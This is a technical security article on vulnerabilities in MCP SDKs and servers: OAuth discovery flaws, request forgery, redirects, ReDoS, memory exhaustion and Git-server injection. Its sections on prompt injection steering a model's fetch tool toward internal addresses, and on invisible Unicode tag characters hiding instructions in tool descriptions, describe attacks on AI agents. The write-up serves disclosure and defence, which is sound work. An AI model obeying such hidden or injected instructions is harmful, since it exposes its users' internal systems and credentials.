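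The updated SDK ties each new registration to the login service that issued it, but registrations that a client stored before the update have no such link. According to the advisory, developers should delete these older registrations once, after which the client registers again. If a client may already have connected to an untrusted server, its developers should also change the client secret and revoke its tokens.

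### The setting that two providers still need

For the two current application providers, the advisory states that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". These providers never receive an `iss` field, because no user logs in. They also don't register themselves. The developer gives them a client ID and a secret or key that somebody obtained in advance, and the SDK has no record of which login service issued them. Only the developer can supply that name:

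```python
provider = ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider(
    server_url="https://tools.example",
    storage=token_storage,
    client_id="nightly-report",
    client_secret=secret,
    issuer="https://login.example",
)
```

With the last setting, the SDK requests a token only if it finds a document whose issuer is exactly `https://login.example`. Otherwise it stops with an error. If a developer makes a typo, the login fails, which is easy to notice, and the SDK doesn't send the secret.

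Without the setting, the client uses "whichever authorization server discovery yields" (Model Context Protocol, *client_credentials*). The setting will become compulsory in version 3.0, according to the same page. Until then, applications written for the old version keep working and stay vulnerable. For the leak between clients, the TypeScript maintainers instead made version 2.3.0 reject unsafe code immediately.

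The 1.x SDK warns developers who leave out the setting, but most will never see the warning. Version 1.30.0 uses Python's standard deprecation warning. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that, by default, Python shows this kind of warning only for code in the file that someone runs directly. In a larger application, the login code is usually in a module that the main file imports, so the warning would not appear. The login works and the dependency list shows a patched version, so developers have little reason to suspect a problem.

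The 2.x SDK uses its own type of warning, which the maintainers chose because Python does show it. In a nightly job, though, the warning ends up in a log that somebody has to read. If a framework creates the provider for the application, the developer may not be able to pass `issuer=` until the framework adds an option for it.

Old examples add to the problem. In late August, before the fix, code in the SDK's guide for nightly jobs created a `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` without an issuer. The samples in the Model Context Protocol documentation now include one, but developers who copied the earlier code have to add it themselves.

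A leaked signed statement does less damage than a leaked client secret. The private key never leaves the application, and a statement signed by the SDK's own helper expires after five minutes by default. Each statement also names the login service it is meant for, so a statement addressed to `auth.tools.example` should be useless at `login.example`. On the affected versions, however, the false document could list `login.example` as its source, and the client would then sign a statement for the real service and send it to the attacker. The SDK also accepts a ready-made statement, which stays the same whichever login service requests it.

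### Earlier reports by Felix Billières

Felix Billières, a penetration tester who publishes as Elliot Belt, described the attack in early 2026. *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* quotes code from the Python SDK that reads the login service's document and returns it without checking the issuer. Billières ran a malicious server and a test client that used the SDK's parsing functions, and the server captured the authorization code, the random string and a client secret.

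This is almost certainly the defect described in the September advisory, because the missing check and the stolen items are the same, although two details differ.

In Billières's test, the client first registered with the attacker's server, which gave it a client ID and secret, so the attacker gained nothing by getting that secret back. The code and the random string are valuable, but the genuine login page would work only if the attacker gave the client an ID that the real service recognises. In the attack that the advisory describes, the theft is more serious because the client already has a secret from the real service.

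His test server also gave its own name as the issuer, so the first fix he proposes, comparing the issuer with the address the document came from, would not have stopped his test. He also proposes requiring all the addresses in the document to share one origin. That would block the attack in the table above, but also Google, whose login page is on `accounts.google.com` and whose token endpoint is on `oauth2.googleapis.com`. His third proposal is to make the `iss` check compulsory, which would catch a server that gives its own name as the issuer if the real service sends the field.

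Billières reported the flaw through Anthropic's disclosure programme, which closed the report as a duplicate. By his account, Anthropic confirmed that the analysis was accurate and the attack viable, but had no patch yet. He links the problem to a public proposal in the MCP project to make the `iss` check mandatory. The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification requires a client to record the issuer before it sends the user to log in.

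Another post by Belt, *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, describes a different flaw at the same stage of the login. In *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), an attacker makes someone else's program send requests to addresses that the attacker can't reach. When an MCP server refuses a request, it can send the client the address of the Protected Resource Metadata. The Python and TypeScript SDKs fetched whatever address the server gave, even one inside the client's private network. The Python SDK compared the metadata with the server's address, but only after sending the request.

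In a test, Billières configured a client to connect to port 8080 on his machine, and it also sent a request to port 8888 because the server directed it there. The attacker normally can't see the reply, so the attack is mainly useful for finding internal services or triggering actions in them. The client sends no login credentials, and issuer checks would not stop the first request, because the client sends it before it has an issuer to check. Anthropic closed this report as a duplicate too.

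A security library for Spring AI had a similar flaw, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.springaicommunity/Mcp-Client-Security package*. It fetched login addresses that MCP servers supplied without checking whether they pointed to the internal network, but only if the developer had turned on automatic client registration.

### Tokens issued for another service

Servers can make the opposite mistake and accept tokens not meant for them, as in CVE-2026-111771, the TypeScript SDK flaw with an opt-in fix.

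Suppose a company has one login service for a calendar server and a payroll server. Each access token has an *audience* field, `aud`, that names the service it is for. The TypeScript SDK did not compare this field with the server's own address. The calendar server's operator, who routinely receives employees' tokens, could therefore send one to the payroll server and act as that employee. The Medium rating seems fair because the attacker needs a valid token from the same login service, and the payroll server may still refuse it for other reasons, such as missing permissions.

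According to KIberblick, the updated SDK can make the comparison, but only if the developer passes the server's address to `requireBearerAuth()` as `expectedResource` and makes their own `verifyAccessToken()` function return the token's audience as `AuthInfo.resource`. The server refuses every request if they make only the first change, and the check presumably stays off without warning if they make only the second.

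The maintainers left the check off because the SDK gets the audience only from the developer's function. Turning it on for everyone would have locked all users out of every server whose function didn't yet return the audience. Developers who can't update can protect older versions by having `verifyAccessToken()` reject any token whose `aud` field does not include their server.

The check also depends on the login service putting a precise enough audience in the token. GCVE's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026) describes an error in the login component of FastMCP, the separate library built around the SDK. A client could request a token for one MCP server, but FastMCP issued it for a general address set when the component started. Several servers could then accept the same token, even if each checked the audience correctly.

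Version 2.2.0 of the Python SDK added its own validation of a token's intended service and tightened the issuer checks, according to Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes*.

### Redirects to other domains

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the client to try another address. Because of CVE-2026-111769, rated Medium, the TypeScript SDK could send login credentials to a new address on a different domain. The flaw affects the 1.x package up to 1.31.0 and the 2.x client package from 2.0.0 to 2.2.0.

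The SDK forwarded the session ID and any headers the developer had added, such as an `X-API-Key` header containing a password for the service. Web libraries commonly remove the standard `Authorization` header when a redirect leads to another site, but they can't detect that a custom header contains a secret.

When a redirect has the status code 307 or 308, the client also repeats the request with its full body. The bodies of the SDK's login requests can contain the client secret and a *refresh token*, a long-lived credential for getting new access tokens. If a login service redirected such a request to another domain, the SDK sent any credentials in its body to that domain.

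An attacker who controls an MCP server already receives the `X-API-Key` header from the client and doesn't need a redirect to get it. The flaw matters more when the attacker controls only the redirect's destination. For example, a legitimate server may still redirect to an expired domain that anyone can buy.

Updating to 1.32.0 or 2.3.0 is enough, because the client then follows redirects only within the same origin. KIberblick advises developers to replace any keys that a redirect may already have exposed.

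The Python SDK had the same flaw. Its current rule is nearly as strict, according to Model Context Protocol's *Client transports*. The client follows a redirect only within the same origin, or from `http` to `https` on the same host. Any other redirect makes the call fail with an error that includes the new address, so a developer can add it to the configuration if it is legitimate. This rule applies even if the developer has set the underlying web library to follow all redirects, as the official login example did in August. Developers who copied that example are protected without editing their code.

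Python users got the stricter redirect handling on September 7, almost four weeks before the TypeScript fix. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had fixed the same problem even earlier. OSV's *CVE-2026-53840* (2026), published in June, records that versions before 2026.5.12 forwarded custom headers when an MCP server redirected requests to another origin.

### A login address that ran a command

In the mcp-remote client, the address of the login page was itself dangerous. The client lets hosts that could start only local stdio servers use servers on the internet. These hosts start mcp-remote as if it were a local server, and it forwards their messages over HTTP. It also handles the login, using the TypeScript SDK.

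JFrog, a software security company, found the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, and published it in July 2025. It affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and has a score of 9.6 (Critical). The attack started with the same discovery process as the Python one:

1. The user adds a malicious server's address to the host's configuration, and mcp-remote connects to it.
2. The server refuses the request and leads mcp-remote to a document with the login addresses.
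3. The document's authorization endpoint contains a command hidden in what should be a web address.
4. mcp-remote tries to open the address in the user's browser. On Windows, it did this through a shell called PowerShell, which ran the hidden command.

The attacker could run any command with the user's permissions before the user saw a login page. On macOS and Linux, however, the attacker could start programs but had little control over their arguments. An attacker on the network could do the same to a user who connected to a legitimate server over unencrypted HTTP.

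The user approved a web address, and mcp-remote turned data from that address into a command. The products in the dispute about stdio configurations, by contrast, gave the attacker a field for a command. Issuer checks would not have helped, because the attacker could use their own issuer name throughout and did not need a real login service. A client has to check that the login address it receives from the server is an ordinary web address, and open it without passing it through a command interpreter.

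Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw without requiring users to change any settings. But users typically add mcp-remote to the host's configuration as the command that starts a server, so a scan of dependency files can miss an old copy.

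## Single requests that exhaust a server

In January and October 2026, advisories for the TypeScript SDK described two flaws that let a single request stop a server. One uses up the server's processor time and the other its memory. Neither reveals data. An update fixes the first, but for the second, developers also have to set a limit.

### What happens before the developer's code runs

A typical server handles an HTTP request in this order:

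1. It reads the body of the request into memory.
2. It parses the JSON text into objects.
3. It checks that the objects form a valid MCP message and, under older revisions of the protocol, looks up the session.
4. If the client wants to call a tool, the server checks the arguments against the tool's schema. If the client wants a *resource*, which is data such as a file that the server offers for reading, the server looks for one that fits the requested address.
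5. It runs the developer's function.

The SDK usually does everything up to step 5. A developer may have written a careful check into the function, but the check never runs if the process freezes or crashes in step 4.

Flaws in the earliest steps are the easiest to reach. The Ruby SDK had one in the first two steps, CVE-2026-67432. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-67432* notes that the faulty code ran before the SDK checked the session, so an attacker didn't need a session ID. A server can check the user's login even earlier, because the access token is in a header, which the server can read before the body. This check only stops attackers who don't have an account.

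### A pattern with too many readings

CVE-2026-0621 is a flaw in step 4, in the TypeScript SDK's code for finding resources. A developer can offer many resources at once with a *URI template*, an address with a variable part, such as `photos://album{/id*}`. The asterisk makes `id` an *exploded* variable, which can hold a list of values, so a client might request `photos://album/12,15,20`.

To test whether an address fits a template, the SDK turns the template into a *regular expression*, a compact description of a text pattern. GCVE's *GHSA-8R9Q-7V3J-JR4G* (2026), the advisory, quotes the part that the SDK generated for an exploded variable:

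```text
([^/]+(?:,[^/]+)*)
```

The piece `[^/]+` stands for one or more characters other than a slash. The rest allows any number of further pieces of the same kind, each after a comma. But a comma is also a character other than a slash, so every comma can be either a separator or part of a value. The list `a,b,c` therefore has four readings:

| First comma | Second comma | Values |
|---|---|---|
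| Separator | Separator | `a` and `b` and `c` |
| Separator | Part of a value | `a` and `b,c` |
| Part of a value | Separator | `a,b` and `c` |
| Part of a value | Part of a value | `a,b,c` |

If the address fits the template, the first reading usually works and the search ends at once. If something after the list doesn't fit, the program goes back and tries the other readings one by one until one works or none are left, a process called *backtracking*.

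A list with n commas has 2ⁿ readings, so each additional comma doubles the work. A list of 31 single letters separated by 30 commas is only 61 characters long but has about 1.07 billion readings. The program also tries readings that stop partway through the list, which roughly triples the number of attempts. At 100 million readings per second, 30 commas would take about 11 seconds, 40 commas about three hours and 50 commas more than four months.

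In a *regular-expression denial of service*, or ReDoS, an attacker sends input that makes a regular-expression search take a very long time. Node.js normally runs all of a server's JavaScript on one thread, so the server can't answer other clients until the search ends.

The fix adds two commas to the pattern. Miggo compared the old version with the new one:

```text
([^/,]+(?:,[^/,]+)*)
```

A value can no longer contain a comma, so every comma is a separator and each list has only one reading.

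The flaw affects all versions before 1.25.2. Upgrading to that version fixes it without any change to the developer's code. A server is exposed only if it has a template with an exploded variable and accepts requests from untrusted clients.

For developers who can't update, the advisory suggests removing exploded variables from their templates, which removes the cause. It also suggests rejecting suspicious addresses before the SDK processes them, which works if the developer can put a check in front of the SDK. Its remaining suggestions, timeouts and rate limits, are much weaker. A timer in the same Node.js process can't go off while the search occupies the thread. A timeout in a reverse proxy ends the client's wait, but the server keeps searching. A rate limit does little against an attack that needs only one request.

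This is the only ReDoS vulnerability in He and colleagues' dataset. They again partly blame the MCP specification, this time for not saying how to make parsers robust. That argument seems weak, because the SDK's own code generated the ambiguous pattern, and a specification of message formats would not normally tell developers how to write a regular expression.

### A size limit that did not limit memory

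The October flaw, CVE-2026-111768, is also in step 4, but in the check of a tool's arguments. By default, the TypeScript SDK accepts request bodies of up to 4 MiB. According to KIberblick, it did not limit how many array elements and object keys it would validate. A single request within the size limit could therefore use up the process's memory and crash it with the error "JavaScript heap out of memory". The attacker needs no login credentials. The tools most at risk accept an array or a *record*, an object whose keys the caller can choose.

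A limit on request size does not limit how much memory the server needs to process the request. In JSON, an array element can be as short as a digit and a comma, which is two bytes, so a 4 MiB request can hold about 2.1 million elements. The server has to store each one as a value in memory. Validation can add a copy of the element or, if the element is invalid, an error record with its position and a message. A process limited to 2 GiB runs out of memory if each element takes up 1,024 bytes, 512 times its size in the request.

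This ratio was very different for the Ruby flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-67432* (2026), the Ruby SDK read and parsed the whole request body without a size limit. In SecureLayer7's test, a single 512 MB request increased the server process's memory from 44 MB to 1.66 GB. SecureLayer7 calls this an amplification of about 37 times, but that figure compares memory use before and after the request. Memory grew by a little over three bytes for each byte received. At that rate, a 4 MiB request would have added only about 13 MiB, so a byte limit would have protected the Ruby server well. The TypeScript SDK had such a limit and could still crash, so its validation must have used far more memory per byte.

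Counting elements doesn't catch everything either. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NDBADAT0 · sentinelone/purple-mcp* describes a flaw in an MCP server from the security company SentinelOne. The server's tools accept query text with nested braces, and its code added the same text twice at each level of nesting. The output roughly doubled each time, so 20 levels could make it about a million times larger. An SDK would count the query text as one element because it is a single string. Anthropic found the flaw by analysing the code and had not yet reproduced it on a running server.

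### Why the new limit is off by default

CVE-2026-111768 affects versions 1.3.0 to 1.31.0 of the 1.x package and versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the 2.x server package. Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 add a fix, the `maxToolInputElements` option, which is off by default.

KIberblick advises developers to set the option just above the largest input their tools need, and to lower the request body size limit too. A 100 KiB request body has room for about 51,000 two-byte elements, which would take up 50 MiB at 1,024 bytes each. Developers who parse the body themselves, for example with Express's `express.json()`, have to set the size limit there.

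The maintainers probably left the option off because the SDK can't determine how much input a tool legitimately needs. A weather tool needs one city, but a spreadsheet tool might accept 200,000 cells, and a low default limit would make the spreadsheet tool fail after a routine update. Version 2.3.0 did break servers that shared an object between clients, but that sharing could leak data. A large array is often harmless.

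This is a good argument against a low default, but not against a high one. The SDK already refuses bodies over 4 MiB, which blocks some legitimate requests, and developers who need more can raise that limit. A default limit of 500,000 elements would have affected very few tools and reduced worst-case memory use by about three quarters. At 1,024 bytes per element, a request at that limit would need less than 500 MiB. An attacker could still crash a 2 GiB process by sending five such requests at once, so developers would have reason to choose a lower limit.

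The separate library mcp-framework had a `maxMessageSize` setting, but Mondoo's *CVE-2026-39313* records that the code that read request bodies ignored it in versions up to 0.2.21. Developers who had set it could reasonably think their servers were protected. Version 0.2.22 fixed this.

### Other inputs without a limit

Google's mcp-toolbox, which has its own code for receiving requests, also read bodies of any size into memory, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-14539*.

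In the stdio transport, which has no request bodies, a message ends only at a line break. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53937* (2026) describes how versions 0.7.0 to 0.12.0 of the Kotlin SDK stored all input until a line break arrived. If the other program kept sending data without a line break, memory use grew until the process failed. The Ruby SDK's stdio code had the same flaw.

A server can attack a client in a similar way. OSV's *CVE-2026-53965* (2026) covers versions 0.5.0 to 0.7.0 of the PHP SDK, whose client stored a server's stream of replies in memory without a limit. Its severity score is 6.9 (Medium), partly because the attack requires a user to act first.

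Limits on individual requests don't stop an attacker who sends many small ones. According to GitLab, the Python SDK in its default mode never removed old sessions from memory, even after a client asked to end them. The Ruby SDK removed a session when the client asked, but by default it had no other way to remove one, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Gem/Mcp package* (2026). With either SDK, an attacker could keep opening sessions until the server ran out of memory. A rate limit does help, because the attack requires many requests.

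### How much a crash matters

If a stdio server on someone's laptop crashes, the user loses a tool until they restart the server. CVE-2026-111768 does not affect stdio servers. An attacker can use the Kotlin flaw only if they already control the program at the other end of the connection, and the MCP project's security policy excludes such crashes from vulnerability reports.

On a shared server, one request from one client can interrupt the service for everyone. Requests in progress fail, and clients lose any sessions that the server kept only in memory. The attacker can send the same request again after each restart. Running several copies of the server offers limited protection, since an attacker can stop ten copies with about ten requests.

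Recovery also depends on how the server fails. When a process runs out of memory, it ends, and most hosting systems can restart it automatically. During a ReDoS attack, the process keeps running, so the hosting system has to send it test requests to detect that it has stopped responding. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1616* (2026) describes a flaw in the Python SDK through which a malformed request could make a server return errors until somebody restarted it. According to the record, the impact depends on the deployment and on any "infrastructure-level resilience measures".

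The published scores do not reflect these differences. NVD's *CVE-2026-0621 Detail* gives the ReDoS flaw 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026) gives it 7.5 under CVSS 3.1. Both are base scores, which describe the flaw in general, so each organisation has to adjust them for its own servers. Either is higher than the 7.1 given to the Python flaw that let an attacker send requests into another user's session. For a server that holds customers' invoices, the session flaw is probably more urgent to fix, even though it is harder to exploit. A public weather server has little to steal, so its operator has more reason to worry about a crash.

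## The same flaw in separately written servers

Servers that share no faulty library can have the same flaw if their developers copied the same example or made the same wrong assumption. In October 2026 the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin said that Google, JPMorgan Chase and three other organisations had each fixed a flaw that let outsiders reach private addresses through an MCP server. No single library update can fix such flaws, so each team has to correct its own code.

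### Three flaws in the reference Git server

The MCP project publishes *reference servers* that show developers how to use the protocol. Cyata, a security start-up, found three flaws in one of them, the Git server `mcp-server-git`, according to the TechRadar article *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*.

CVE-2025-68143 was a flaw in `git_init`, a tool that creates a new repository. OSV's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* says that the tool accepted any folder the server process could reach. The server's other tools worked only on existing repositories, but they could then work on any folder that `git_init` had turned into one. The maintainers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25.

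CVE-2025-68145 is a case of *path traversal*, in which a caller supplies a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. An operator can restrict the Git server to one repository, but each call also names a repository path, and versions before 2025.12.17 did not properly compare the two. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. A path can contain `..`, which means the parent folder, so a path that starts inside the permitted folder can end outside it. Comparing the text of two paths can fail even without `..`, because `/work/app-private` starts with the same characters as `/work/app` but is a separate folder. A safe check works out the path's final location, following any links, and then tests whether that location is inside the permitted folder.

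CVE-2025-68144, an *argument injection* flaw, let a misled model pass harmful arguments to Git. The `git_diff` tool compares versions of the code, and the caller supplies a value such as a branch name. Command-line programs usually treat a value that starts with a hyphen as an option, so a caller could supply an option instead, such as one that writes the comparison to a file.

He and colleagues class this flaw as command injection and advise developers to run programs without a shell. That is good general advice, but it doesn't stop argument injection, because Git itself interprets the option. The server has to reject values that start with a hyphen or confirm that each value names a real branch or commit.

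He and colleagues list all three flaws as Critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a Spanish government notice, rates the `git_init` flaw Medium. The right rating depends partly on what else the host is connected to, which a severity score for one server doesn't capture. According to TechRadar, Cyata ran code of its choice by combining the Git server with the reference server for files. Git can run commands that a repository's own files specify, so a tool that creates repositories anywhere is much more dangerous alongside a tool that writes files.

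Unchecked input is also the most common cause of vulnerabilities in He and colleagues' dataset. They attribute 18 of the 24 to it, including flaws in servers, clients and SDKs.

### Teaching examples that people can install

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy for its reference server repository describes the servers as educational examples, "not production-ready solutions", and makes the repository ineligible for vulnerability reports. Yet GCVE (2025) links the `git_init` flaw to an advisory in that repository, so the maintainers have handled at least some flaws there as they would in a product.

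The policy is reasonable because a short example teaches better than one full of security checks, and maintainers have limited time. But the Git server is also a package with numbered releases that anyone can install, and TechRadar described it as Anthropic's official Git server. Someone who installs it to get work done may never read the policy.

The label also doesn't protect developers who copy from the examples, which is what the examples are for. As with the TypeScript SDK's unsafe README examples, updating the package doesn't fix the copies, and a scanner that matches package names and versions would miss them.

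The policy offers a private way to report flaws in the SDKs but none for the reference servers. Reports of a flaw in a reference server that fetches web pages ended up in at least three public issues, which attackers can read as soon as the maintainers do. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, which Mohiuddin signed as Syed (2026), cites these issues as examples of the flaw he later reported to Google and the others.

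### Five organisations with request forgery

That flaw is server-side request forgery, which also made MCP clients send requests into their own private networks during login. Suppose a company's MCP server has a tool that fetches web pages. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the model call the tool with the address of the company's internal wiki. The server is inside the company's network, so it can fetch the page. On a rented cloud machine, the target could instead be the local address that provides login credentials to programs on the machine.

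A fetching tool is more dangerous than the login flaw because its purpose is to return what it fetched.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Mohiuddin found request forgery in software from five organisations:

- **Google.** Its MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned the values that callers supplied, but its web client followed redirects to any address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), a suitable path could therefore lead the toolbox from the intended service to an internal one. Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding.
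- **JPMorgan Chase.** Its server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only domains on a list, and the other accepted any address.
- **Weaviate.** This database company had a module for Google's services whose settings accepted other destinations. The fix limits them to Google's own hosts.
- **DINUM.** The French government's digital directorate runs an MCP server for the national open-data platform. It fetched addresses that came from suppliers of data, so an attacker might only have needed to publish a dataset with a harmful link.
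- **Tangerang.** The city government of Tangerang, in Indonesia, is the fifth.

Mohiuddin says all five have fixed their flaws. Google confirms this in its own case, with a CVE record that covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and an advisory that credits him. He says JPMorgan's disclosure team also confirmed the finding, which he describes as medium severity. Google's flaw scores 8.0 (High), which already accounts for the lack of reported attacks. Mohiuddin also says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

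### Copied code, a shared assumption or an old web problem

In May 2026, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no common code or owner would all produce it. He believes the five cases confirm this.

JPMorgan's case supports him best. The bank had *forked* its server from an Amazon Web Services project, meaning it copied the code and developed it separately. According to Mohiuddin, the original never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so the flaw came from something JPMorgan added. JPMorgan's developers also knew that a fetching tool needs a restriction, since they gave one to the first tool.

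The servers' developers probably all assumed that a tool's arguments come from a trustworthy source, perhaps because they think of the model as part of their own system. The Git server's flaws also fit this explanation.

The five confirmed predictions mean little without a count of the servers Mohiuddin examined and found safe, because he was looking for this flaw. The Weaviate flaw was in a module's settings, which is rather different from a tool that fetches any page.

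The flaw isn't specific to MCP either. *Otto Support*, an article by the security company Bishop Fox, calls request forgery an old web vulnerability "in new packaging" and discusses further cases in mcp-atlassian, Microsoft's MarkItDown and the agent OpenClaw. Web developers made this mistake long before MCP existed, so some would presumably have made it under any protocol. MCP increases the danger by encouraging developers to offer fetching as a tool and by letting a model that can be misled choose the address.

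Akamai found flaws in three MCP servers for databases: Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. The Doris flaw was SQL injection, in which a caller's input changes the meaning of a database query. Across the three, Akamai also found missing login checks and data that anyone could read. These separate mistakes are evidence of weak security checks in MCP servers generally, rather than of one recurring flaw.

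### Why so many address checks fail

Several developers did try to block private addresses and failed. A safe fetch has to do four things, all of which Syed's draft recommends in some form:

1. **Check the numeric address, not just the name.** The ckan-mcp-server project looked only at the text of the host name. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53509*, it blocked `localhost` but let through other names for the same machine until version 0.4.106.
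2. **Recognise every form of a private address.** The same address can have several spellings, and some special addresses also lead to the local machine. A tester's report on DevGuard describes how mcp-searxng, even in its "hardened" mode, returned content from a local test service because it missed some of these forms.
3. **Connect to the address it checked.** Otherwise an attacker can use DNS rebinding between the check and the connection, with the MCP server in the browser's place.
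4. **Repeat the check after every redirect.** The mcp-url-downloader server checked the first address properly and then followed redirects without checking them, according to VulDB's *dmitryglhf mcp-url-downloader 0.1.0 Server-Side Request Forgery*. Google's toolbox also followed redirects without a check.

A published fix may be incomplete. The package mcp-fetch-server had a function for recognising private addresses, but it didn't work. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions <1.1.0* (2025) advised users to install version 1.1.0. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) then listed a request-forgery flaw in version 1.1.0, with a score of 9.2 (Critical). The new flaw is in the functions that validate the address, and version 1.2.0 fixes it.

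These failures suggest that telling developers to "validate the URL" is not enough. The mcp-fetch-server developers understood the danger and still released two faulty checks.

### Hidden text in tool descriptions

An experiment with malicious tool descriptions also supports a common cause. A host may show a tool's description to the user for approval before giving it to the model. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether the user and the model can receive different text.

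Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes *tag characters*, which correspond to ordinary letters and digits but are invisible in most programs. An attacker can write "Formats code neatly." and add an instruction in tag characters. The model receives the whole text, including the instruction, but the user sees only the harmless sentence.

Rashidi built a malicious server with eight techniques, including this one, and a client that recorded what arrived. The other techniques included putting instructions in the description of a parameter and changing a tool's description after the user had approved it. The test had these results:

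| Question | Techniques, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Did the harmful content reach the text meant for the model? | 8 |
| Did it pass a simple keyword filter? | 4 |
| Was it also invisible in the simulated approval view? | 1 (tag characters) |
| Did the protocol require approval again? | 0 |

Rashidi then repeated the test with three Python server libraries and got the same result for every technique. The paper concludes that the gaps come from the protocol, not from errors in one library.

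The libraries are much less independent than this suggests. Two of them are the low-level and high-level interfaces of the official Python SDK. The third, the separate FastMCP library, has its own code for managing tools but uses the official SDK's message types. Rashidi acknowledges that a bug in this shared code could produce false agreement.

A bigger problem is that the test could hardly have produced different results for different libraries. A server library is supposed to deliver a tool's description unchanged, so identical results show mainly that all three did so. Rashidi's own code then applied the keyword filter and simulated the approval view by removing invisible characters, and it would produce the same result from the same text whichever library delivered it. Even testing three completely unrelated libraries would therefore have added little evidence.

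The specification supports Rashidi's conclusion better than the experiment does. According to the paper, the specification doesn't require the approval view to match what the model receives, or require new approval when a description changes. But a host can do both without any change to the protocol. To find out whether hosts do, a researcher would have to give the same description to several real ones, such as Cursor, VS Code and Claude Desktop, and look at what each displays. Rashidi knows of no mainstream client that reveals tag characters, but did not audit any. The experiment also didn't test whether a model would obey the hidden text.

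Mohiuddin's cases are stronger evidence of a repeated mistake, because the organisations wrote the faulty parts separately and each could have got them right.

### What an SDK could provide

An SDK could include a fetch function that makes all four address checks, so developers don't have to write their own. Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, already has a similar function for downloads. Its code, which Glama reproduces, converts host names to numeric addresses and blocks private networks and the addresses that supply cloud credentials. The official SDKs could also have used such a function when fetching login metadata.

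The function could block private addresses from its first release without breaking existing servers, because none would be using it yet. A developer whose tool needs the company wiki could add the wiki to a list of exceptions. But the function would protect nobody until developers replaced their old fetching code with it.

When the work moves into a library, one mistake can affect every product that uses it. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) describes request forgery in the AI library for Laravel, a framework for web applications. Two of the library's adapters fetched files from addresses supplied by users without checking those addresses. A shared function is probably still the better choice, because so many separate attempts have failed and maintainers can fix a shared function with one release.

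A shared function for fetching pages would not have helped if JPMorgan's developers had forgotten to use it in their second tool. Reviewers could search for tools that fetch pages in any other way, but operators would still need a second layer of protection. Syed's draft recommends using the operating system or the server's container to limit the server's outgoing connections. This limit applies to all the server's code, including parts where a check is missing or faulty.

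A path checker would be simpler to write. It would take the permitted folder and the requested path, and return the final location or an error. This would have stopped the path traversal in the Git server. Ideally, it would also open the file, because an attacker who can write to the folder might otherwise replace part of the path with a link after the check.

Argument injection is harder to prevent in an SDK, which can't detect whether a piece of text will end up on a command line. But SDKs already check a tool's arguments against its schema, and a schema can require text to match a pattern. If SDKs included a ready-made type for names that can't start with a hyphen, a developer writing a Git tool could block the attack with one line of code.

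An SDK's client code could reveal hidden text by marking tag characters in a description before the host displays it. It would need an exception for the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. Hosts with their own client code would have to add the check themselves.

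## What the July 2026 revision of the protocol fixes and what it hands to developers

On July 28, 2026, the MCP project published a revision of the specification that removed sessions and tightened the login rules. Some earlier attacks need a session, so they no longer work against software that uses only the new revision. But most servers still accept the old protocol, and the library versions written for the new one contained several of the old flaws. The revision also lets servers pass some of their data to the client between requests, so server developers need to write new checks.

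### One request instead of a session

Under the previous revision, calling a tool over HTTP took at least two requests. The client first sent `initialize`, and the server could answer with a session ID for the client to attach to later requests. The new revision needs only one request, simplified here:

```http
POST /weather HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: get_forecast
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

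{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"},
            "_meta": { ...protocol version and client capabilities... }}}
```

The `_meta` field contains what the client and server used to settle in the opening handshake. A client can find out in advance which versions a server supports by sending `server/discover`, which every server must answer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, found that the new design makes clients and servers much simpler to write, which should also give developers fewer chances to make mistakes.

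The changelog lists several removed features that attackers had used or could have used:

| Removed feature | What an attacker can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Session ID | Send requests into someone else's session with a stolen ID |
| Separate stream for a session's messages | Take over the victim's stream, as in the Ruby SDK |
| `tasks/list` | Ask the server for the IDs of other clients' tasks |
| Requests that the server starts itself | Have a malicious server question the user when the client has asked it for nothing |

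Two clients can still use the same request ID, so the leak between clients in the TypeScript SDK does not depend on any of these features. An attacker who learns a task ID some other way can still use it if the server doesn't check who sent the request.

Some applications need to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. For these, the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a tool return a *handle*, an identifier that the model passes back as an argument in the next call. A handle can have the same weakness as a session ID if the server accepts it from anyone. It is also in the model's context, so an attacker might use prompt injection to extract it. The SDK processes a handle like any other argument, so the server's author has to compare the handle's owner with the user named in the access token.

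### Stricter rules for login

The login rules have changed with every revision:

| Revision | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules for login |
| March 2025 | Optional login over HTTP, based on OAuth 2.1 with PKCE |
| June 2025 | Servers must name their login service and accept only tokens issued for them |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a web address instead of registering |
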